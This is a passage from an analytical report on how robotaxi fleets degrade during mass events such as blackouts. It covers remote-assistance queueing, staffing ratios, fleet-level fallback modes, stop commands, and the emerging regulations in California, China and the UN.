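This example assumes 800 cars, roughly the number in the blackout area, and 70 agents. The Voice of San Francisco reports about 70 agents for the whole company, so assigning them all to one city is generous. An assumed handling time of 30 seconds is also rather short. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) assumed one minute, and *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) assumed five. The table gives the lower bound on the mean response time in minutes. All its driving and handling times are assumed.

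| Driving time between requests | 30 seconds per request | 1 minute per request | 5 minutes per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.5 | 1.4 | 47 |
| 4 minutes | 1.7 | 7.4 | 53 |
| 2 minutes | 3.7 | 9.4 | 55 |

If each request takes 30 seconds, the agents reach saturation when the cars drive about 5.2 minutes between requests. When the cars ask less often, some agents are free and nearly every car reaches one at once. When they ask more often, all 70 agents are busy, and each minute less of driving between requests adds a minute to the response time. If request times and answer lengths vary randomly, the true average response time is slightly above the bound. The gap is widest at the saturation point, where the average is about 37 seconds instead of 30.

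The number of cars stopped in the street rises even more steeply. At any moment, at least 38 of the 800 cars are stopped if each drives for 10 minutes between requests for help, 240 if each drives for 4 minutes, and 520 if each drives for 2. Vivek's model shows what may happen if many of those cars are stopped at important junctions.

If all 800 cars asked for help once in the same minute, 70 agents taking 30 seconds per request would answer the last one within six minutes. A backlog would last only if cars kept asking, for instance because the traffic lights at the next junction were out too.

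The example can be checked against the December blackout. Its 70 agents, at 30 seconds per request, can answer 140 requests a minute. Even if all of that day's roughly 7,000 crossings of dark signals had happened within one hour and each had prompted a request, Waymo's agents would have received only about 117 a minute. They still fell behind, so either the assumed numbers are too favourable or the cars also sent many requests unrelated to the signals. Waymo could settle this by publishing its handling times and the number of agents working between 5 and 6 pm.

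### Why staffing for average demand fails

On ordinary days, cars ask for help at unrelated times, so the total number of requests stays fairly steady. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) cites press reports that Cruise's cars in San Francisco prompted a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles. At an assumed 12 mph, that is one every 12 to 25 minutes of driving.

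Suppose that each of 800 cars drives for 20 minutes between requests for help, and that each request takes an agent 30 seconds. On average, about 20 agents are busy. With 30 agents on duty, about 98% of requests get an immediate answer.

If a power cut reduces every car's driving time between requests for help to an assumed 4 minutes, the mean response time with the same 30 agents rises to at least 9.3 minutes, and at least 560 cars are standing at any moment. With 40 agents, twice the number needed for the normal average load, the mean response time would still be at least 6 minutes. An operator would need at least 89 agents to keep it near 30 seconds, or at least 160 if the cars asked for help after every 2 minutes of driving.

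The usual safety margin is too small because it covers only random variation between cars, which largely averages out in a big fleet. A blackout raises demand for help from all the cars in the area at once, so having more cars doesn't smooth it out.

Daw and colleagues analysed a similar problem in which requests arrive in batches, but each batch is created by a request from one car. The car sends its current state to the support centre, where a simulation generates many possible futures and a pool of people advises on them, sometimes several people on the same one. If batches of n tasks arrive at random, the variance of the number of busy people is (n + 1)/2 times what it would be if the same tasks arrived separately.

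Suppose that the tasks keep 100 people busy on average. By a normal approximation, keeping the chance of a shortage at 1 in 1,000 takes roughly 130 people if tasks arrive one by one and roughly 170 if they arrive in batches of ten. Daw and colleagues therefore warn that treating batches as single arrivals at a higher average rate always leaves too few staff. They add that bursts in quick succession may closely resemble batches. Requests from hundreds of cars reaching dark junctions at dusk come in such bursts.

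### Published ratios of staff to vehicles

Most published studies find that a few people can support many vehicles. Hickert and colleagues simulated traffic on the interstates of three California counties for one Wednesday in August 2018. In the simulation, a remote supervisor had to watch an automated car at a merge if the car and a vehicle on the highway could both reach the merge point within five seconds.

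Hickert and colleagues estimated that with 25% of traffic automated, Los Angeles County would need 32 supervisors at the peak, compared with up to 5,067 if each automated car were watched for its whole trip. The average was 8.1 supervisors, so a team sized for the average would be 24 people short at the busiest moment of a normal weekday. The estimates leave out breaks and the time people need between tasks.

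They then estimated the staff needed for very high reliability with a formula from *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021). The formula gives the share of cars that need a supervisor and can't get one immediately. A single team for all three counties needed fewer people than three separate teams, and the difference grew with the required reliability. However, the formula assumes each car needs supervision independently of the others. In a storm over all of southern California, cars in all three counties would need help at once and use up the shared reserve.

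Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, studied remote driving, in which a person steers the truck for the whole trip. For freight tours in the Netherlands, 0.6 drivers per truck were always enough to avoid delays, and about 0.4 were enough if small delays were acceptable. Fewer drivers than trucks are enough because a truck needs no driver while it loads or unloads at a dock.

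Benjaafar, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Human in the Loop Automation*, found that a taxi service with remote drivers can improve when it has fewer drivers than cars. Some cars are then idle at any time, so a free one is more likely to be near the next customer. The effect depends on how busy the service is.

Goodall calculated that 19,072 people working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if every car were automated and asked for help once per 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars in California needed a human to take over in 2018. He then considered an emergency in which all the cars in Boston, about 147,000 at any given moment, need remote drivers at once. The national staff could drive only about one in eight of them. If each car needed just one five-minute answer, the last would get it after about 40 minutes, provided that all 19,072 people were on duty at once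 and none was helping another city.

| Source | What the staff do | Vehicles per person | Timing of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madadi and colleagues | Drive trucks remotely | About 1.7 to 2.5 | Simulated freight schedules |
| Hickert and colleagues | Watch merges in Los Angeles County | About 160 at the peak | One ordinary weekday |
| Goodall | Answer rare requests | About 600 on the road | Independent requests |

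The ratios differ so much mainly because the tasks differ. A person who has to drive a truck for an hour can't look after as many vehicles as one who watches merges for a few seconds each. Comparing Waymo's ratio of about 43 cars per agent with these figures therefore can't show whether it is good or bad. None of the three figures was calculated for a day when one event makes most of the vehicles ask for help at once, though Goodall's Boston example shows how quickly such a day would overwhelm his staff.

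### What the queue formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a car drives off once it has its answer. In a line of robotaxis, however, only answering the first car helps, and the cars behind it may ask for help while they are blocked. If half of all answers went to cars that couldn't move (an assumed share), the 70 agents would be only as effective as 35. With the assumed 30 seconds per request and 4 minutes of driving between requests, the bound would rise from 1.7 to 7.4 minutes. The agents would do better if they knew which car was blocking the others.

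The bound also applies only to the average, whatever order agents answer in. A car in front of a fire station may wait far longer than one in a quiet street unless someone moves it up the queue. Smith has seen companies with poor systems for ranking, assigning and reassigning requests when there are too many. He thinks this can make delays spiral beyond what the staff shortage alone would explain. One possible reason is that the scene changes while a car waits, so the agent needs more time to understand it, which lengthens the queue further.

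Sharing agents between cities works much better than staffing each city separately when the trigger is local, but it loses this advantage when a faulty map or server affects every city at once. Suppose that Waymo's other 2,200 cars each ask for help once an hour (an assumed rate), with the same 30 seconds per request, and that agents serve these requests first. The requests occupy about 18 agents and leave 52 for the blackout, which raises the bound for San Francisco with 4 minutes of driving from 1.7 to 3.7 minutes. If each city instead had its own staff in proportion to its cars, San Francisco would have only about 19 agents, and the bound would be over 17 minutes.

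Finally, the formula assumes that requests and answers get through, which they don't if the mobile network fails. A slow network may be harder to recognise than a failed one, because video just takes longer to load and each request takes more of an agent's time. Waymo's later account of the blackout points to a backlog, although Smith had also speculated soon after it that the agents could reach the cars but the cars rejected every suggestion as unsafe. Rejected answers would still matter in a scene that the software can't resolve, because the car would go straight back into the queue.

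## Designing degraded behaviour for a whole fleet

Designers of fallback rules for a single car usually assume that stopped cars are rare and that help comes quickly. For example, under Waymo's confirmation rule for dark traffic signals, a car ordinarily gets confirmation quickly, and its wait delays other road users by only a few seconds. The rule doesn't depend on how many other cars are waiting, because that number is normally close to zero.

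When one cause stops hundreds of cars, it often slows help too. A degradation policy for a fleet therefore has to account for how many cars have already stopped, and where. It also has to distinguish between causes, because a response that works for one can do harm with another.

| Cause | What still works | Response | What would make it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | Sensors, driving software, stored map | Drive on locally to a safe stopping place | Stopping in the lane to wait for help |
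| Outside event, such as a blackout | The cars and usually the connection | Tell the cars the context, so that they ask less | Letting every car ask about every junction |
| Suspected software defect | The connection, the staff, perhaps the older version | Narrow the ODD, take no new trips, return in waves, roll back | Telling the cars to drive more decisively |
| Suspected compromise | Whatever does not use the suspect channel | Rely on those functions and ignore the channel | Sending an urgent update through the channel |

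The last column matters because an operator often has to act before it knows the cause. More decisive driving helps if cars hesitate at junctions because the power is out, but it removes the last check if they hesitate because new software misreads the junctions. Recalling every car makes sense for a software defect, but in a blackout it sends the whole fleet through more dark junctions on the way to the depot. Until the cause is clear, the operator can stop accepting new trips and stop sending cars into the affected district. Both steps can be taken in its dispatch service, and they do little damage in any of the four cases.

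### A lost connection

A car that loses its connection can usually still drive, but it can't receive advice, orders or news of closed roads. It should therefore drive to a place where it can stand for an hour without blocking anyone. On an elevated road with an exit every 2 km, a car travelling at 60 km/h reaches the next exit within two minutes, so stopping in the fast lane is hard to justify if only the connection has failed.

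The June draft of China's mandatory safety standard would require the system in the car to carry out a reasonable control strategy by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 数智研究社.

When cars lose their connection, the operator can have each one wait a different time, chosen at random between one and ten minutes, before it heads for the kerb. After a two-minute outage, only about one car in nine will have begun to pull over. If every car waited exactly one minute, the whole fleet would start to pull over in an outage of 61 seconds. With random waits, however, some cars drive for up to ten minutes without help, possibly towards a street that the police have just closed.

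Cars also need separate stopping places, so that they don't all look for space in the same street. While the connection works, the operator's server can reserve a place for each car and update it as the car moves. If the connection fails, the car keeps its last reservation. Without reservations, cars can still spread out by choosing at random from a stored list. If 200 cars choose from 400 places, about 158 find their place free and 42 have to choose again. In practice more will have to choose again, because human drivers will have parked in some of the places. An operator can rent spaces and keep them empty, but it then pays every day for spaces it rarely uses.

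All of this assumes that the main driving software works. If it fails, an independently built fallback, which is a second, simpler system, only has to bring the car to a suitable stop. It should have its own computer and power supply and some sensors of its own, and it should not need the servers or maps that may have failed. Engineers can test it more thoroughly because it does less.

A fallback written by a different team adds hardware to every car, and its benefit is uncertain because it would still share some failures with the original software, as the experiments with separately written programs showed. Every car also carries the same fallback, so a fault in it affects the whole fleet, like the Cruise rule that made a car pull over with a person underneath. Since the fallback rarely runs, such a fault can stay hidden for years. Having empty cars use it regularly at quiet hours would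 expose some faults but cause a few awkward stops.

### A blackout and other outside events

During the December blackout, each car handled a dark signal as an isolated problem and sometimes sent an agent a query about it. Someone at Waymo already knew that the power was out across a third of the city, but the cars could not use that information.

Waymo's staff can now mark a region as experiencing a blackout, and the cars there receive this as context for what they see. With that context, a car has less need to check each dark traffic signal with a remote agent, so the agents get fewer requests. This is the clearest deployed example of a fleet-level degradation policy, because one decision by the operator changes how all the cars in a region respond to dark signals.

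A modest effect on requests could be enough. In the earlier example with 800 cars and 70 agents, suppose the setting doubles each car's driving time between requests from 4 to 8 minutes. The lower bound on the mean response time then falls from 1.7 minutes to 30 seconds. The minimum number of cars standing at any moment falls from 240 to about 47, because the agents are no longer saturated.

However, the setting weakens a check that Waymo had introduced out of caution, and the company has not published crash or request figures from a later outage that would show how well the cars drive with fewer checks. Power also returns street by street, so a marked region soon contains working signals, and the cars must still stop at any red light they can see. If staff forget to remove a mark, cars could keep driving with too few checks for days, which is a reason to let marks expire unless someone renews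 them.

If the mobile network fails along with the power, the cars never receive the mark. A car could be allowed to infer a blackout on its own, for instance after meeting three dark signals in a row, but a camera fault could also make the signals appear dark.

Crowds require a different measure. On 4 July, limiting the number of cars in a district with few exits would probably have kept most of the stuck cars out, but it would also have meant refusing rides on one of the evenings when people wanted them most.

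#### Clearing the junction without an answer

A more general measure is to let a car's onboard system decide to clear a junction. A car that has waited for, say, 30 seconds may cross slowly and stop at the first free place beyond, even if no agent has replied. This helps keep cars from stopping in junctions, where they block the most routes, and it works without a connection.

The risk is that the car was right to hesitate, for example because a police officer is directing traffic or a fire hose lies across the road. Waymo's recalls over construction zones and manually directed traffic show that its cars sometimes misjudge such scenes. The authority should therefore not apply where the car detects emergency lights or people directing traffic, although this exception fails if the car doesn't detect them.

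#### Reserve staff and triage

In the 800-car example, 30 agents were enough for a normal day and at least 89 for a blackout. Keeping the other 59 on duty around the clock at an assumed $30 an hour would cost about $42,500 a day, or $53 per car. On-call staff are much cheaper, but they need time to start work, so they could have arrived before the surge in San Francisco but not before the sudden stop in Wuhan.

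Triage, or ranking requests by urgency, can make the existing staff more effective. Suppose 100 cars stand in 20 lines of five, and each line can move once its first car has an answer. If agents answer the first cars first, they free all the lines with 20 answers, whereas answering in random order takes about 96 on average. The robotaxis that Smith saw blocking each other in San Francisco needed this kind of ordering.

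Waymo told city supervisors in March that it had created a kind of triage system and given its hotline dispatchers more training, according to SFCTA. Its representatives would not say when the company would have more capacity to respond. Ranking also takes effort when it is hardest to spare, because a person or program has to work out which car is first in each line.

### A suspected software defect

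When the operator suspects a defect in the driving software, letting the cars carry on locally is less attractive. The operator's first step is to narrow the ODD to exclude the conditions in which the fault appears, as Waymo did with freeways and, less reliably, with floods.

If that isn't enough, the cars take no new trips, finish the ones under way and return to their depots, where the operator can roll back to the older version. They should return in waves. If 200 cars arrive within 20 minutes at a depot whose gate admits four a minute, 80 get in during that time and the other 120 queue outside in a line about 840 metres long. If the operator instead calls in 40 cars every ten minutes, each wave can get through the gate before the next arrives.

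The drawback of returning in waves is that the last cars start their journey 40 minutes after the first. If the defect is dangerous enough, cars should stop in the nearest car park instead of driving across the city. The manoeuvre that gets them there must not depend on the suspect function, as the one in the Cruise accident did.

When a fleet is withdrawn over a suspected fault, most of its passengers will travel with human drivers instead. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the withdrawal may have caused more crashes than it prevented. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody attributes those crashes to the operator.

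### A suspected compromise

An attacker who controls the server that sends updates or orders can reach every car that trusts it. When the server is suspected of being compromised, the cars should rely on functions that do not use it. They should keep the last software and map they verified before the suspicion arose, refuse new ones, and drive to a stopping place on a list stored on board. They should also refuse any order sent through that server to roll back to an older version.

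The operator still needs a way to reach the cars, so it could maintain a second command route with separate equipment, staff and cryptographic keys (secret numbers a car uses to check that an order is genuine). Either route alone could switch a car to local operation, but restoring normal service would require both. An attacker who controlled only one route could then interrupt the service but not take over the driving.

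A car that is allowed to reject orders might also reject a legitimate one, such as an instruction to leave the area around a fire. The second route is another target for attackers, and securing it costs money. Splitting a fleet into groups with separate servers, like the 20 networks in the Manhattan study, would limit how many cars one intrusion can reach, but it would also slow the delivery of urgent safety corrections.

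### Modes with a way in and a way out

These responses are difficult to put together during an emergency, so an operator can define them in advance as fleet-level modes. Each mode needs an entry condition and an exit condition. The thresholds in this table are invented, and an operator would have to derive its own from its records and simulation.

| Mode | Enter when | What changes | Leave when |
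|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Many signals go dark, or a storm or large crowd is likely | Call in staff and keep empty cars out of the area | Nothing has happened for an hour |
| Regional | Cars wait over a minute for an answer | Send the context, begin triage, take no new trips in the area | Waits have stayed under 20 seconds for half an hour |
| Return | A shared defect is likely, or 20 cars block lanes in one district | Take no new trips anywhere, return in waves | Staff have removed the cause and a small group has driven without trouble |
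| Local | A car has had no contact for one to ten minutes | Drive to the reserved stopping place | Contact has been stable for several minutes |

The limits for leaving a mode are stricter than those for entering it. If the regional mode began and ended at a wait of one minute, small changes in the wait would switch it on and off repeatedly. The cars should also leave the local mode at slightly different times, because hundreds of cars reconnecting in the same second can overload a server that has just recovered.

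Conditions for entering a degraded mode work best when they depend on something the operator measures itself. In December, a limit on waiting times would have applied regardless of when PG&E expected to restore power. A fixed limit will sometimes trigger a mode that a sensible manager would have avoided, so the operator may want to let the manager on duty cancel the mode and record the reason.

Modes make the system more complicated, and staff may handle a mode badly the first time they use it. Some disasters also fit several rows of the first table at once. An earthquake can cut power and communications, damage roads that the cars' maps show as open, and keep remote staff and tow crews from working. Koopman told Reuters that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly" (quoted by Cyprus Mail). Smith and the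 law professor Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that covers all of these conditions, including a city's dependence on automated vehicles. They want local officials involved because these officials are often well informed but have little authority over the cars.

### The stop command

The simplest fleet mode is an order that stops every car. Operators and regulators have good reason to want one, because a dangerous fault may spread faster than anyone can diagnose it. But the order is also a shared point of failure. If someone sends it by mistake, or an attacker sends it on purpose, it can cause the blockage that the rest of the policy is meant to prevent.

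The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems mentions remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in an archive of vehicle regulation documents. A British paper from October, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), describes remote termination as disabling automated driving features until someone withdraws the order. A second British paper lists it as one reason for a car to fall back to its stopped state. Sending this order to a whole fleet would therefore make every car look for a place to stop at the same time.

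An operator can reduce the danger by sending the order to one group after another. With 800 cars in 20 groups and one minute between groups, a mistaken order that staff notice after three and a half minutes has reached 160 cars instead of 800. But the last group also gets a genuine order 19 minutes late, which is acceptable for most suspected defects but not if cars are driving into people. The operator could also require two people to approve the order, and have it tell cars to clear junctions and traffic lanes before they stop. A faster version without these steps might be justified for a few extreme cases, with a senior manager's approval.

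### Whether an unsure car should stop or proceed

People who favour stopping point out that a crash can kill someone, while most delays are short. When the software's confidence is low, there is reason to doubt its decisions. Waymo's cars caused trouble at flooded roads and construction zones because they kept driving. Stopping also gives a person the chance to notice what the software has missed. It is a defensible choice for a developer with a new system and a small fleet.

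The case for proceeding is that a stationary car isn't necessarily safe, as the rear-end collisions in Wuhan and the delayed ambulance in San Francisco showed. Human drivers are also unsure at a dark junction, but they edge forward and make eye contact with others. A car that never does this delays everyone behind it and puts them at risk of a collision.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different numbers of cars in mind. The crash risk from proceeding grows roughly in proportion to the number of cars that proceed, but the harm from stopping grows faster because stopped cars delay each other. A car that should stop if it is the only one affected may therefore do less harm by proceeding if 199 others have already stopped.

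An operator that considers only its own losses will have its cars stop too often, because crashes expose it to liability, recalls and the possible loss of its permit, while most of the harm from an obstruction falls on other drivers and the city. Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are effectively subsidising the development and operation of automated vehicles. According to SFCTA, San Francisco officials and Waymo agreed at the March hearing that the company relied too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

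### Comparing the harm from continuing with the harm from degrading

The dispute becomes more manageable with a rule that puts both kinds of harm on the same scale. Let q be the probability that continuing normally leads to the feared accident and H the harm if it does. Let e be the share of such accidents that the degraded behaviour would prevent, and D the harm that the degraded behaviour causes by itself. Degrading is then better if

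q × e × H > D

If several modes are possible, the operator would choose the one with the largest q × e × H − D, or continue normally if that value is negative for all of them.

A Waymo-like car at a dark junction can either cross or, as its degraded behaviour, wait for an agent's confirmation. Suppose that crossing without confirmation leads to a crash once in 50,000 times, that an agent would prevent half of these crashes, and that the average crash at this low speed does $100,000 of harm. Asking for confirmation therefore prevents an average of 1/50,000 × 0.5 × $100,000, or $1, of harm per crossing.

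To estimate the cost of waiting, suppose a person's time is worth $20 an hour. On an ordinary evening the answer takes 10 seconds and holds up five people. In the blackout it takes five minutes and holds up 20. A longer stop may also obstruct an emergency vehicle. At least three Waymo cars did this in December, when there were 1,593 stoppage events, which is about one obstruction per 530 stoppages. If an obstruction does $50,000 of harm on average, this risk adds about $94 to the expected cost of each long stop.

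| | Ordinary evening | Blackout with a backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Crash harm avoided by asking | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Delay to people nearby | $0.28 | $33 |
| Risk to emergency services | practically 0 | $94 |
| Better choice | Wait for the answer | Cross |

The same car should ask for help at a junction on one evening and cross it without asking on the other. Most of the harm in the blackout comes from the small chance of blocking an ambulance or fire engine, which a policy based on average delays would not account for.

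Darkness and confused drivers could make crossing more dangerous than assumed. But waiting in the blackout would be justified only if asking prevented at least one crash of average severity in about every 785 crossings, or about nine over the 7,000 dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed that day. Such a rate is conceivable only if something is seriously wrong with the cars. If a new software version misread dark junctions so badly that one crossing in 200 led to a crash, asking would be worth $250 and waiting would be better, though keeping the cars away from junctions would be better still.

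An operator won't have reliable figures for this calculation during an emergency, but it can use the calculation beforehand to set the thresholds for its modes. Suppose each additional car waiting in the district adds five cents to the harm from one more wait, because answers get slower and queues longer. With the ordinary evening as the baseline, crossing becomes the better choice at the fifteenth waiting car. A single-car rule can't use this threshold, because the car has no count of the others waiting.

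Many people will object to weighing injuries against minutes of delay, and the dollar values are open to dispute. One answer is to apply the rule only within a limit on crash risk. China's new standard requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. An operator could apply this standard to blackouts, letting its cars proceed only if they meet it in those conditions, and then compare the remaining harms. It would have to show that the cars meet the standard in tests at dark junctions, since good results at working signals would not be enough.

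### A floor under the minimal risk condition

For four years, Smith has pushed for a change to J3016, the SAE standard that defines the levels of automation. He wants it to set a minimum quality that a stop must have to count as a minimal risk condition. Without that minimum, a developer can describe almost any stable stop as successful, including one in the middle of a junction.

Smith applies a similar test to cars that wait for remote assistance. If the car keeps moving safely or reaches an MRC while it waits, it is Level 4. If it simply pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably the better label. He wrote that he did not know which description fitted Waymo's system. Under this test, a robotaxi that stands for several minutes at a dark junction would be hard to call Level 4.

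A floor would also help close the gap that SAE found in the UN reporting rules, because a stop in an unsafe place would then count as a failure to reach an MRC.

The lane is sometimes the best available place to stop. A strict rule against stopping there would count it as a failure when a car with a broken driveshaft does so, or encourage developers to keep damaged cars moving when they can't detect what is ahead. Smith's comparison with a human driver avoids most of these problems, because a human whose car had a broken driveshaft would also stop in the lane.

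A test that compares each car with a human driver is less useful for fleets than for single cars. When 200 cars look for 60 kerb spaces, each of the 140 that end up stopped in a traffic lane can pass, because a human driver would not have found a space either. A minimum standard for fleets would need a second condition, such as a limit on how many cars one operator may have standing in a district's traffic lanes at the same time. To comply, the operator would have to reserve stopping places or keep fewer cars in the district.

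In February 2026, Chinese regulators came close to setting a minimum standard for degraded operation in single cars. Their draft rules for Level 3 cars included a "minimal risk strategy" for when a driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). The system can then move the car and stop it where it doesn't hinder traffic.

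### What the rules require of cars and of fleets

Most existing rules for degraded operation concern a single car. California's are the main exception. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules requiring companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. It also covers emergency geofencing, in which local officials order an area cleared of automated vehicles. The emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

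The 30-second limit addresses the hotline overload in December. San Francisco's emergency department made only 31 calls that day, so a few people with no other duties could probably have answered them all. The rule gives an operator a reason to staff its hotline separately from the agents who help the cars.

The geofencing rule applies to a fleet as a whole. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that a company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave and avoid the area, though the cars may take longer to get out. If officials closed a large district during a blackout, the cars that received the order would have to drive out through junctions without working traffic lights, and cars without a connection would not receive it. Small zones around an actual emergency are likely to work better. According to the announcement, the DMV can also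 restrict the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. These powers let the agency limit a shared risk before every car has shown the fault.

China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance, so the June draft's requirement for local control has probably survived in some form. The standard addresses the automated driving system in a car and the manufacturer's safety management. It would deal with the cause of the Wuhan stoppage, if the reported cause is correct, but a hundred cars can each meet a requirement for local control and still try to stop at the same kerb.

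Some Chinese cities regulate the staff as well. Under Shanghai's measures for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October, a company must send people to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, says that Shanghai normally requires one remote safety officer per car but can approve up to three cars per officer. At that limit, 900 cars would need 300 officers, compared with about 21 at Waymo's ratio of February 2026. The officers may have more to do than Waymo's agents, but the requirement ensures that staff numbers grow with the fleet. The 15-minute limit is written for one immobilised car, and an operator that always meets it for single cars could still be unable to meet it for a hundred at once.

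UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted six months later, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. The regulation governs the approval of vehicle types and relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An authority could use the safety case to ask about simultaneous failures. One paragraph of the regulation concerns unreasonable disruption to traffic, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a proposal for revised guidance on it. A pause that is reasonable for one car may be unreasonable for a fleet, but type approval normally examines one vehicle at a time.

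| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| California, 30-second response | In force | The operator's staff |
| California, emergency geofencing | In force | The whole fleet in an area |
| California, limits on fleet size, place, speed and weather | Adopted | The whole fleet |
| Shanghai, help within 15 minutes and staff ratios | In force for tests and demonstrations | Single cars, with staff in proportion to the fleet |
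| China, GB 44721-2026 | Published, in force from July 2027 | Single cars and their manufacturer |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Awaiting adoption | Vehicle types and their manufacturer |

New rules and guidance may narrow the gap. Britain has suggested considering UN requirements for how a car must perform when expected remote support doesn't arrive, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that the work plan several governments proposed in November aims for final draft amendments by January 2029. In the United States, the federal regulator is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on remote assistance and emergency responders. If Waymo keeps to its reported plans, it will have 20,000 cars on the road before the UN amendments are ready.
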